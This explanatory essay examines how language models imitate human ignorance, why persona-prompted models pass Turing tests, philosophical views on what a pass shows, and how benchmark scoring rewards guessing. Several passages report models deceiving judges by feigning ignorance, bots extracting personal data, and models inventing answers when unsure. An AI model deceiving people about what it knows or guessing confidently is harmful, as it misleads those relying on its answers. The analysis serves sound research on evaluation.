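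Two models were each asked 96 questions about real items they were supposed not to know, and neither ever claimed to know one. But in a larger experiment, five models rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts. Each of the five rated the real items higher.

Real items with a bad record scored about the same as their twins on average, because two opposite effects largely cancelled out. The real items scored 0.36 points lower when the question was about safety, as with household chemicals and food additives, but 0.44 points higher when it was about companies and civic organisations, perhaps because even a company with a bad record sounds more real than an invented one.

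Lee and colleagues had no human comparison group, and a person who has never heard of psyllium husk might still prefer it to "Psyllyer humb" because it sounds more like a real product. The effects are also fairly small, whereas a model playing an expert who could use its knowledge rated good items at least 2.8 points above bad ones. The instruction to be ignorant seems to have removed most of the influence of the model's knowledge, but probably not all of it, so a simulated person can deny knowing about something and still behave a little as if they knew about it.

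### Remedies

The simplest way to stop a model from using a fact is not to show it the fact. Balog and Bakken imitated a child's limited memory by having the model read the text and write down at most four facts. It then answered all the questions from its notes, without the text. In another version, the model saw the question first and kept at most two facts that seemed relevant. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B, with two comparisons at the bottom.

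| Method | Difference from the pupils' average score | Correlation with the pupils on question difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 28 points | 0.24 |
| Prompt for a below-average reader | 28 points | 0.22 |
| Right answers spoiled at random | 0.1 points | 0.22 |
| Four facts from the text | 4 points | 0.30 |
| Two facts chosen for each question | 24 points | 0.46 |
| Random guessing | 31 points | 0.41 |
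| Other real pupils | 3 points | 0.90 |

Keeping four facts brought the average close to the pupils', and choosing two facts per question better predicted which questions were hard, but neither version did both. Even the best correlation was only slightly higher than that of random guessing. Guessing does surprisingly well, presumably because questions with several boxes to tick are harder to guess than true-or-false questions, and the pupils also found those with several boxes much harder.

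The results also don't show that the model remembered what a child would. When Balog and Bakken had it list twelve facts and kept four at random, it did about as well as when it chose the four most important itself. The results seem to come mostly from the limit on the number of facts.

Withholding information worked much better for Zhang's characters. He replaced each event a character could not perceive with what the character could still observe, such as someone putting something away. This lowered the average leak in the open-weight models from 61 points to zero and hardly affected the use of permitted facts. But the method only works if the system already has a record of what the character knows. It also can't remove facts the model learned in training, so a machine could still give the melting point of aluminium.

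Models can do the filtering themselves, with less success. Zhang had them rewrite the scene from the character's point of view before answering, but they also left out information the character was allowed to know. Use of permitted information fell by 29 points for speech and 41 for private messages. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, wrote only that someone had spoken Japanese, not what they said, even when its character understood Japanese. Asking a model to list what the character could perceive, and then to answer from the list, reduced leaks by about 65% and lowered the use of permitted information by only two points. This method failed when the model put the secret on the list.

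A second model could also check the replies. In the "tandem" method of Kang and colleagues, a base model writes several replies and an assistant model picks one without changing it. This gave the best combination of accuracy and variety in their dialogue tests. An assistant model might be able to reject replies that show too much knowledge, but their tests measured how closely the conversation resembled a real one, not how well the models imitated ignorance.

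An and colleagues used a program instead of the language model to choose simulated students' errors. They divided algebra into 864 small pieces of knowledge and gave each simulated student a probability of having mastered each piece. For every question, the program randomly determines whether the student gets each necessary step right. If the student gets a step wrong, the program picks the wrong answer that mistake would produce, if it can identify one. For example, a student who mixes up miles per dollar and dollars per mile chooses the equation with that fraction upside down. The language model only writes an explanation for the answer.

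With this method, the weakest simulated students got 44% right and the strongest 85%. Their errors also had specific causes, unlike errors introduced at random. But An and colleagues designed the students themselves, so the results show that they can control a simulated student's ignorance, not that it resembles a real student's. Such a map is also much easier to prepare for algebra than for everything a judge might ask about.

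Another approach is to train a model on records of what real people did. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first trained a small Qwen model on the combined records of many learners, so that it picked up common mistakes. They then trained a separate copy on each individual's records. They tested 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 mathematics students.

In chess, the trained copies predicted a player's next move 51.5% of the time, compared with 23.2% for GPT-5.4, which had a description of the player and examples of past play. Much of this difference may come from training on chess in general, since Maia2, a program trained on human games but not on these individuals, reached 45.4%. In mathematics, the trained copies matched 63.8% of the students' answers and GPT-5.4 matched 61.2%.

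These two scores count correct answers as well as mistakes, so they don't measure how well the copies imitate ignorance. The English test is more relevant because it compared the rate and types of errors in simulated essays with those in the learner's own. The trained copies scored 0.56 out of 1, against 0.51 for GPT-5.4. This modest improvement required records of the person being imitated. A machine in a Turing test could learn to imitate one person in advance, but it would need data on that person's ignorance about every subject a judge might raise.

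### Why models can still pass Turing tests

Models with persona prompts have won more than half of their Turing test games, even though a model can score 97% when it plays a child. These results are compatible because a short conversation rarely checks knowledge item by item. Judges in the five-minute San Diego games seldom tested knowledge or reasoning, while researchers studying simulated pupils asked hundreds of questions and compared the answers with those of real pupils.

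A few questions would not show the difference very clearly either. Suppose a judge knows that a pupil gets 69% of certain questions right and a model playing one gets 97%. If the questions are independent, four right answers out of four favour the machine by only about 4 to 1. Ten out of ten would favour it by about 30 to 1, but a typical judge in those games sent each witness only about four messages.

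Aher and colleagues point out that a machine in Turing's game has to simulate only one person, while their experiments require a representative sample. Some people do know the melting point of aluminium, so one witness who knows it is only mildly suspicious. The problem becomes obvious when most of 1,500 simulated people know it, but no judge talks to that many copies of the same machine.

In a chat, the machine can also say "no idea", whereas most tests of simulated pupils required an answer to every question. A judge who reads that reply cannot see the small differences in ratings that revealed that Lee and colleagues' respondents were simulated.

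None of these studies had a judge trying to spot the machine, so we can't infer from them how long a model could keep up the pretence. The leading models that Zhang tested were much better than the open-weight ones at holding back what they knew, and might also be better at imitating pupils. But a judge who asked thirty questions from published norms would be giving the model a test much closer to those in the pupil studies than to a normal five-minute chat. A prompt that only told the model to act less knowledgeable would probably not be enough to pass it.

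## What passing the test is evidence of

Language models have passed short Turing tests while playing characters who know less than the models do. Philosophers and AI researchers disagreed about what a pass would show long before any machine passed. Some take a pass as evidence of intelligence. Others think it shows only that the machine resembles a human, that people respond to it in a certain way, or that it is good at deceiving them. A pass that depends on feigned ignorance supports some of these conclusions better than others.

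### What a pass shows and what a failure shows

Turing defended the claim that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence, meaning that anything that passes is intelligent. He did not defend the claim that passing is necessary, and he accepted that a machine that thinks in its own way might fail.

The second claim is false because a machine could fail the test by knowing too much. It might reason, learn and converse as well as any person, but fail because it also gives the exact melting point of aluminium and names every capital city when a judge asks. Failing for that reason would not make it unintelligent. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), mentions a similar case, an intelligent machine that doesn't act intelligently because its program makes it believe that doing so is against its interests.

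A machine that is intelligent but fails the test because it knows too much is not a counterexample to the claim that whatever passes is intelligent. A counterexample would have to pass without being intelligent. Critics who say that machines can fail the test by knowing too much have a good reason not to trust a failure, but they have not given any reason to distrust a pass.

### Turing's appeal to equal treatment, and Moor's version

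Turing's main argument is that we should judge machines as we judge each other. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, on this view, the only way to be sure that a machine or another person thinks is to be that machine or person. In practice we follow a "polite convention" that everyone thinks, and go by what people say and do. If a machine could defend its sonnet line by line under questioning, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still dismiss its answers as empty signals.

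We know more about other people than what they say. They have brains like ours and grew up much as we did, so when they talk as we do, we have good reason to think that similar processes produce what they say. We have no such reason with a machine. Turing's argument still shows that it is unfair to demand certainty about machines when we don't demand it about people, but not that the same conversation is equally good evidence in both cases.

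In *An analysis of the Turing test*, the philosopher James Moor (1976) pointed out that if the question of whether machines can think is meaningless, as Turing said, nobody can tell whether the imitation game is a good replacement for it. The game interests us only because it seems to be connected with what we ordinarily mean by thinking.

Moor therefore treats a pass as inductive evidence, which makes a conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes him as saying that a machine's success in a "rigorous" test would give us good enough evidence to infer that it was intelligent. Block notes that defining intelligence as the ability to pass would make it absurd to ask whether a machine that had passed was really intelligent. On Moor's reading, the question makes sense, and what we later learn about the machine could change the answer. Turing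 did not want a definition either. In 1952, he said that if he had to define thinking, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing" inside his head.

The strength of a pass as evidence of intelligence depends on how often an unintelligent machine would pass the same test, and feigned ignorance can raise that rate considerably. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intelligent machine would pass a demanding test 60% of the time and an unintelligent one 2% of the time. A pass would then multiply the odds that the machine is intelligent by 30. Now suppose the judges accept "no idea" and changes of subject as normal human replies. The intelligent machine might then pass 75% of the time, but an unintelligent one that dodges most questions might pass 25% of the time, so a pass would multiply the odds by only three.

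Ignorance weakens the evidence in this example because a program can easily produce wrong answers. A believable pattern of ignorance is much harder, and it is hard to see how an unintelligent program could keep one up for a hundred questions. Passing against a judge who checked the pattern would be better evidence of intelligence than passing on right answers alone. The passes so far are not of this kind, since few judges in the San Diego games tested knowledge at all. When researchers have checked models' pretended ignorance question by question, the models have usually done badly.

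### Block's machine of stored replies

People who deny that passing the test is enough to show intelligence usually think it matters how a machine produces its answers. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) illustrates the disagreement with two comparisons. Those who distrust the test think intelligence is like a cold, which a boy can fake by coughing and staying in bed, because a real cold needs a germ. Those who trust it think intelligence is like fluency in Italian, which nobody could fake by speaking perfect Italian for an hour.

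Block tries to describe a machine that shows every outward sign of intelligence without being intelligent. The number of strings of sentences that a person can type in an hour is enormous but finite, so a large team with unlimited time could in principle list every hour-long conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the team might write them as Block's Aunt Bertha would if her nephew asked her to answer silly questions on a teletype.

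The machine stores the whole list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. It can respond sensibly for an hour to anything the judge says. But Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the people who wrote the list did all the thinking.

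Block compares it to a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We would stop calling the man a genius when we learned his method. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

The standard reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block uses an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block accepts this but says it doesn't matter, because he is attacking the idea that intelligence simply *is* the capacity for sensible conversation. That is a claim about what the word means, so a counterexample only has to be conceivable.

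This is a good answer to anyone who defines intelligence by the test, but it hardly affects Moor's view, which only requires that machines that pass be intelligent in practice. Shieber makes a similar point using interactive proofs from computer science, in which a questioner becomes almost certain of something by asking questions the other party can't prepare for. He grants that a pass doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But a machine that fits in the physical universe can't pass by storing every conversation, so a pass is very strong statistical evidence that it did something else. He adds that this defeats only Block's argument, and that another argument against the test might succeed.

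LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed with a persona, was not looking up whole conversations, because even a short game has too many possible ones to store. If a judge sends four messages, as was typical in the five-minute San Diego games, and each is one of Block's 10¹⁵ sentences, a machine that looked up its replies would need entries for 10⁶⁰ different sequences. The Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and LLaMa-3.1-405B has about 4 × 10¹¹ parameters.

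Ignorance makes this reply weaker. A machine that answers every question needs separate entries for whales and Budapest, since a sensible answer about one is usually useless for the other, but it can say "No idea" to both. The more ignorance judges accept, the fewer replies an unintelligent machine has to store. Block uses this himself when an imagined critic objects that a machine with old recordings couldn't discuss the latest news. He replies that it could play a Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for 25 years. He also points out that people misread questions, get bored and ramble. A machine that only had to do as well as most people might therefore manage with relatively few stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks.

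For current language models, this is mainly a problem with the test as evidence. Other tests show that these models can answer hard questions, so they don't need to plead ignorance to save memory. But a judge who hears only "no idea" can't tell whether a machine is hiding its knowledge or has none.

### French's seagulls

The psychologist Robert French, in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), agrees with Turing that anything that passes the test is intelligent, but argues that the test demands far more than intelligence. He imagines two philosophers on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They can't agree on what flying is. Moving through the air is not enough, because a thrown pebble does that, and neither is having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. So they adopt a Seagull Test, in which they watch a seagull and a supposed flying machine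 on two radar screens and certify that the machine can fly only if they can never tell which is which.

The seagull test rightly excludes pebbles and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats and probably every other species of bird. Anything that passes certainly flies, but in practice the test detects only seagull-like flight. French thinks the Turing test likewise detects only human-like intelligence.

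French argues that a judge could always catch the machine by asking about associations that people pick up by living. The judge puts the questions to a group of people beforehand, then sees which witness's answers are closer to the group's. One method is to time how quickly a witness recognises that "butter" is a word, since people do this faster just after seeing "bread". Another is to ask witnesses to rate invented names out of ten. "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a breakfast cereal, partly because it suggests "ugly" and "blob". "Flugly" is quite a good name for a child's teddy bear, perhaps because it also suggests "snugly" and "cuddly", but a poor one for a glamorous film star. The judge could also ask for ratings of ordinary things, such as dry leaves as hiding places (French suggests about four out of ten) or banana splits as medicine.

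French thought banning such questions would not help, because a serious test of intelligence has to include analogies and unusual categories, and people use the same associations to deal with those. He concluded that only a machine that had experienced the world as we do could pass.

That conclusion looks less secure now. French was thinking of programmers who would have to enter the associations one by one, but a language model learns from text by millions of people who have hidden in leaves and named teddy bears. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French (2012) accepted that large collections of data might let a computer answer many questions about people's reactions and feelings. He still expected questions about the body to reveal that it was a machine. For example, if you press your palms together with the middle fingers folded down, you can't separate your ring fingers. Somebody may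 have described this online, but French thought there were thousands of other such facts. He predicted that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future. Models have since passed short games, but mostly against judges who made small talk, which hardly tests his claim.

His scoring method also has a flaw. Individual people differ from the average, so a machine that had learned the average ratings could match them more closely than the human witness does. If the human's ratings were typically two points from the average and the machine's only one, the judge would pick the machine as the human.

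General-knowledge norms record which facts people from a particular culture have come across and remembered, much as French's surveys record their associations. A judge who catches a machine because it knows the melting point of aluminium has learned that it is not an ordinary person, just as the radar in French's analogy would show that a helicopter is not a seagull. The philosophers in that analogy allow tests of whether a machine dips in flight as a seagull does, though dipping may have nothing to do with flying. Not knowing the melting point of aluminium may likewise have nothing to do with intelligence. A machine that learns to imitate this ignorance becomes more like a human being, but we have no more reason than before to think it is intelligent.

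### Hayes and Ford on imitation as a goal

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argue that passing the test is a bad goal for their field. One reason is that the test is an experiment designed to find no difference between the witnesses. If the judge can't tell them apart, there may be no important difference, or the judge may have asked the wrong questions. Hayes and Ford also say the test detects only complete success, so it can't measure progress.

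Recent experiments report win rates, which measure partial success. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have picked it about half the time, so they must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The result is therefore evidence that GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than real people did, not that its conversation was indistinguishable from a person's.

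Hayes and Ford's other main argument is that to win the game, a machine has to constantly monitor the impression it makes and hide any talent that people lack. They say this would produce "an artificial con artist" rather than an artificial intelligence. Building such a machine is like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. Copying birds was reasonable when nobody understood flight, but engineers made rapid progress only after they stopped, and the same may be true of copying people.

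Feigned ignorance is a good example of the beak. Training a model to say that Sydney is the capital of Australia makes it less useful to almost everyone who asks. Imitation does have some uses that Hayes and Ford overlook. A teacher trying out an exam on simulated pupils needs them to make mistakes. But the teacher would want to compare those mistakes with real ones, which a judge can't do in a short conversation.

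### Proudfoot and Rapaport on the judge's response

On a different reading, intelligence depends partly on how the judge responds. In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends "as much" on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, takes this literally and compares intelligence to colour. On one common view, a tomato is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light, even if it looks grey to somebody at dusk. She thinks Turing understood intelligence similarly, and gives his criterion roughly as follows: a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average judge in an unrestricted imitation game.

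Each part of this wording has a purpose. "In the actual world" excludes Block's machine, which is merely conceivable. An average judge is one who is not an expert on machines. "If", without "only if", means that a machine may fail and still be intelligent. Proudfoot argues that her reading also explains the odd design of the game. If Turing had only wanted to measure what a machine could do, he could have given it a list of tasks, without a second witness or deception.

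The historian of science Bernardo Gonçalves objects that this makes intelligence subjective, and that researchers might as well build a machine simply to deceive. Proudfoot replies that the game controls for personal bias, because the judge questions two hidden witnesses and any tendency to see human qualities in whatever is talking should help both equally. She also sees no reason to think that a machine built only to deceive would do better than others. This second reply is less convincing now that a persona prompt has doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. The prompt helped the model deceive without making it more capable in any ordinary sense.

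Proudfoot's criterion also has a gap, because a judge in the imitation game decides which witness is human, not which one appears intelligent. The two usually go together, since the people we meet can think. But one San Diego judge chose a witness for not knowing something that any AI should know, so that witness seemed human by seeming less capable. The opposite happened to Cynthia Clay, whose knowledge of Shakespeare made her seem like a machine. Proudfoot could reply that a judge who believes a witness is human also believes that it thinks, but the judge would then be inferring this from the witness's species, not responding to any intelligence in its answers. A pass won through feigned ignorance therefore gives her criterion little support.

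Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, goes further than Proudfoot in giving priority to the judge. He compares the test to a television cooking contest, which is won by whoever the judges like best. He argues that what intelligence really is matters less than whether we take a machine to be intelligent, because that determines how we treat it. He therefore thinks Turing was right to replace the question. Proudfoot denies that intelligence is in the eye of the beholder, because her criterion depends on a standard kind of judge under standard conditions.

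Rapaport distinguishes between credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation and compare the machine with ordinary people, and incredulous judges, who are experts, probe aggressively and compare it with an ideally intelligent person. He thinks language models pass with credulous judges but fail with incredulous ones, because they lack abilities such as caring about truth, learning from experience and making plans of their own. He admits that models may already have some of the abilities on his list. Planning is the clearest case, since current models carry out long tasks by themselves.

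If a machine feigns ignorance, a judge having a friendly chat may find "no idea" reassuringly human, but an expert judge looking for the best human thinking will probably count it against the machine. To satisfy both, the machine would have to work out which kind of judge it was talking to.

Rapaport worries mostly about trust. People who think a machine is intelligent tend to believe its output, and he advises them to be more sceptical. He describes a Google AI summary that merged two men called David Alan Grier, one an actor and the other a professor. People also have reason to be sceptical of a machine that withholds information to seem human.

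### Standing in for a person

Jones and Bergen think the test measures how humanlike a machine is, and so whether it could take a person's place in a short conversation without the other party noticing. They do not treat their results as direct evidence of intelligence. The results support this reading, because the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, and a few paragraphs of instructions can't have doubled its intelligence. A lack of intelligence may have been the main thing that would give a machine away when Turing was writing, but other differences matter more now that machines can converse fluently.

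This conclusion is fairly safe, but it doesn't extend far beyond the conditions of the test. A machine that can replace a stranger for five minutes may not be able to replace a friend or a colleague. The conclusion still holds if the machine convinces people by feigning ignorance, since seeming not to know things is part of seeming human. But passing this way shows only that the machine can replace somebody to chat with, not a doctor or a librarian, who would have to give the answers.

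A model that successfully substitutes for a person has also deceived somebody. In UC San Diego's account of the research, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be very good at it. He thinks people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human. Bergen worries about bots that persuade people to reveal their social security numbers or vote for a particular party.

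On this reading, the test measures deception, so a pass is stronger evidence when the model feigns ignorance, for example by saying "no idea" about something it knows. However, the models were following instructions, so the games are good evidence that models can deceive people when told to, but very little evidence about whether they would do so otherwise.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* (2025), argues that the result hardly matters, because the test measures human gullibility. He had made the same argument in 2014 about Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy. Most of the time Goostman could not answer properly, so it changed the subject or made a joke, and Marcus thinks it contributed nothing of lasting value to AI. He accepts that today's models are better systems, but points out that GPT-4.5 needed instructions to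 play a young introvert who used slang, and that fooling people for a few minutes is much easier than fooling a trained judge for hours.

Gullible judges can't fully explain why language models passed, since judges in the same experiments usually recognized ELIZA as a machine. Language models also passed later fifteen-minute games, which partly addresses the complaint that the games were too short. Nobody has yet addressed the complaint that the judges were untrained, since none of these experiments taught judges which questions to ask and then gave them hours to ask them.

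Feigned ignorance supports Marcus's comparison up to a point, since GPT-4.5's persona excused gaps in its knowledge, much as Goostman's did. But Goostman's gaps were real, while GPT-4.5's were feigned and would disappear in almost any other test. The imitation game is poor at revealing this difference, which is a good reason not to use it to compare the two systems.

Marcus would prefer a "comprehension challenge", in which a machine watches a television programme it has not seen before and answers questions about it, such as which characters in *Succession* are lying to whom. He estimates that a proper version might cost 25 to 50 million dollars, and in 2025 he bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance. Feigning ignorance in that test would lower a machine's score.

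## How human error should count when language models are scored

When a language model gets a fact wrong, somebody usually replies that people get it wrong too. In the Turing test, this fully excuses the error, because making the same mistakes as people helps a machine pass. In other evaluations, whether it excuses the error depends on what the score is for.

The reply that people make mistakes too can mean that the model is no worse than the person who would otherwise have answered, which is a claim about usefulness. It can also mean that the mistake does not show a lack of ability, because people who have the ability make the same mistake. Either claim may be right, but both need a proper comparison with people.

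### When the defence is fair

The people and the model have to answer the same questions under the same conditions. If the people had ten seconds and three options while the model had unlimited time and could search the web, the people's mistakes don't excuse the model's. Someone also has to have actually tested the people, because most of us are poor at guessing what others know.

To claim that a model is as useful as a person, we also need to show that their mistakes do about the same harm. A friend who answers "Sydney, I think" when asked for Australia's capital has warned you to check. The friend's mistake also reaches only a few listeners, while a popular model may give the same wrong answer to everybody who asks. A second copy of the model will often repeat the error, whereas people who disagree can correct each other.

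Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, addresses the claim about ability using the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip despite knowing the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a Mandarin conversation lacks the knowledge.

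Psychologists who study infants and animals routinely have to distinguish lacking an ability from failing to show it. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so clumsiness may explain the dropped toys. Sometimes the failure persists under a fairer test. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

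Firestone recommends similar care with machines. Researchers can give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or give each a version of the task that suits it. In one of his examples, an image-recognition network labels a meaningless pattern a "crossword puzzle". No person would say that unprompted, but the network had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made participants choose from such labels too, the participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

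Nick Cammarata defended GPT-3 by blaming the prompt for its wrong answers. The children who answered questions they knew to be silly are a human equivalent. In both cases, the wrong answers were poor evidence of what the model or the children could do.

This argument is more useful for defending a model's reputation than for protecting its users. Someone who asks for advice depends on the model's actual performance, and a wrong answer does the same harm whether or not the model could have given the right one.

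### Baselines that nobody measured

Firestone also warns against comparing machines with people at their best. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation". In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that critics examine machines' performance very sceptically but rarely ask how well people would really do.

René Peinl and Johannes Wirth nearly made this mistake in *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering*. They wrote 110 questions, many about everyday knowledge, and expected people to score around 90%, but the 87 people they tested averaged 70.1%. The best model scored 71.8%, about level with the people. Compared with the expected 90%, it would have seemed about 18 points worse.

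Only 26% of people noticed that an electric train produces no smoke, and only 5% saw that a car with a top speed of 120 km/h won't accelerate to 200. None of the models got the train question right. It is fair to say in the models' defense that people get this question wrong too, since most of these people did, but they still did better than the models.

The measured figure comes from students and university staff, with a median age of 23, who answered in a foreign language for no reward. Some of them did not know enough about Margaret Thatcher. Native speakers, older people or people with money at stake might have scored closer to 90%.

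Whether a language model outperforms humans can depend on which humans are tested. The list of tests that accompanies Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives two human scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Experts with PhDs get 65%, while skilled non-experts get 34% even with access to the web. A model that scored 50% would be well above the non-experts but well below the experts.

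Many test developers give no human baseline, or say little about how they obtained it. Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025) and concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm claims about how models compare with people. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 reports on tests that combine pictures and text. Of these, 52 give no human baseline, and only one of the other 49 mentions a time limit for the people, so readers usually can't tell whether people and models were tested under the same conditions.

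Some standards now call for this information. *BetterBench* (2024) gives a benchmark full marks on this point only if it reports a human score, how researchers measured it, and whether they tested experts or ordinary people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, also asks developers to state any differences between the human test and the model's.

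### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

Even with a perfect human baseline, evaluators must still decide whether a model should get credit for a human mistake. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) decided it should not. Their benchmark, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and superstitions, most of which invite a false answer that some people believe. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. A model that answers "arthritis" gets no credit, although many people would say the same.

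An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. A model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by never answering, so Lin and colleagues also measured whether answers were informative. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The larger models in a family were generally less truthful than the smaller ones, apparently because they had learned popular falsehoods better.

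The gap between 58% and 94% needs careful interpretation. Lin and colleagues tested about half of the questions on GPT-3 and removed most of those it answered correctly, which made GPT-3 look worse than it would on a random sample. Gigerenzer and colleagues found the same problem in quizzes for people. The questions also target mistakes that many people make, so the 94% human baseline can hardly describe those people.

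TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, does not include it among the nine tests in its main index. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer models may well have been trained on the answers. In 2025, Alexander Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could score about 80% on a multiple-choice version without using the questions.

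*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the training models receive after learning to predict text reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The false answers that remain are often about things on which people have no shared belief. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

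Nobody could excuse those answers by saying that people get Kalai's birthday wrong too. A stranger would normally say "no idea".

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues explain such answers in two stages. A model that learns to predict text can learn spelling rules from many examples, but no pattern links a person to a birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model at this stage to invent at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

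Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this, because a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know".

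People respond to the same incentive in exams, but they also learn outside school that making up a birthday is embarrassing. Developers judge models mostly by exam-style tests.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. Suppose a model or a person has a probability p of being right. The average score for answering is then:

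p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, so answering is worthwhile if you are more likely right than wrong. The penalty is three points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints two, but the formula gives three) and nine at t = 0.9.

People would score badly under the strictest of these rules. Suppose someone answers only when they feel more than 90% sure, as the instructions ask, but these answers are right 80% of the time. On average, they would earn 0.8 points and lose 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points per answer, for a net score of −1.0, so they would do better not to answer. The 80% figure is realistic for tricky questions, because people in the 1977 experiments were right 80% of the time when they gave odds of 100:1.

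People would do better on ordinary questions. The German students who compared randomly chosen cities were right on 90.8% of the answers they marked as certain, which would earn them about 0.08 points per answer. On the quiz questions, they would have lost about 1.8 points per answer at the same level of certainty. The students faced no penalty and might have been more careful if they had.

Under the rule, a person or a model loses no points for not knowing, and a wrong answer receives the same penalty whether the mistake is common or bizarre. Kalai and colleagues admit that the rule is crude. It makes no provision for hedged answers such as "Sydney, I think", and it penalizes a date that is wrong by a day as much as one that is wrong by a century. A reply that points out a false premise would need to be scored separately.

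Stating the threshold t matters as much as setting the penalty. If nobody says how bad a wrong answer is, a cautious model and a bold one may both be reasonable. Once the threshold is in the instructions, the same model can guess freely in a pub quiz and hold back on a medical question.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and abstentions. In the October 2026 version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (4%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) had the lowest rates. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 55% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

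These differences have little to do with how much the models know. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-highest share of questions correctly, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Willingness to guess also changed between OpenAI's previous releases without much change in knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 92%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell to 51% in GPT-6 Astra with only a modest gain in accuracy.

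Anthropic's models fall towards the upper end. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% of the October questions right, the highest share at the time, and had a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it must have answered 22% of the questions wrong, or about 69% of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its hallucination rate imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and about 5% wrong.

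Which of the two models scores higher therefore depends on the penalty. The table shows what they would score per 100 questions under the rule of Kalai and colleagues if they gave the same answers at each penalty.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 (the net score) | 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 45 | 2 |
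| 0.9 | 9 | 18 | −130 |

Nobody told the models about these penalties, and Fable might well have abstained more often if somebody had. The bottom row shows what happens to a person who relies on answers given without that warning, and for whom one wrong answer undoes nine right ones. (Most people could not have chosen Carbon anyway, since Google had released it only to selected users, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).)

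Some scores now discourage blind guessing. In its October index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on these questions a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%. Suppose that non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, and that a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and leaves the other 40 blank. One more right answer would add 0.1 points to its index score, and one wrong answer would subtract 0.125. Guessing would raise the model's expected score only if the guess had more than about a 56% chance of being right.

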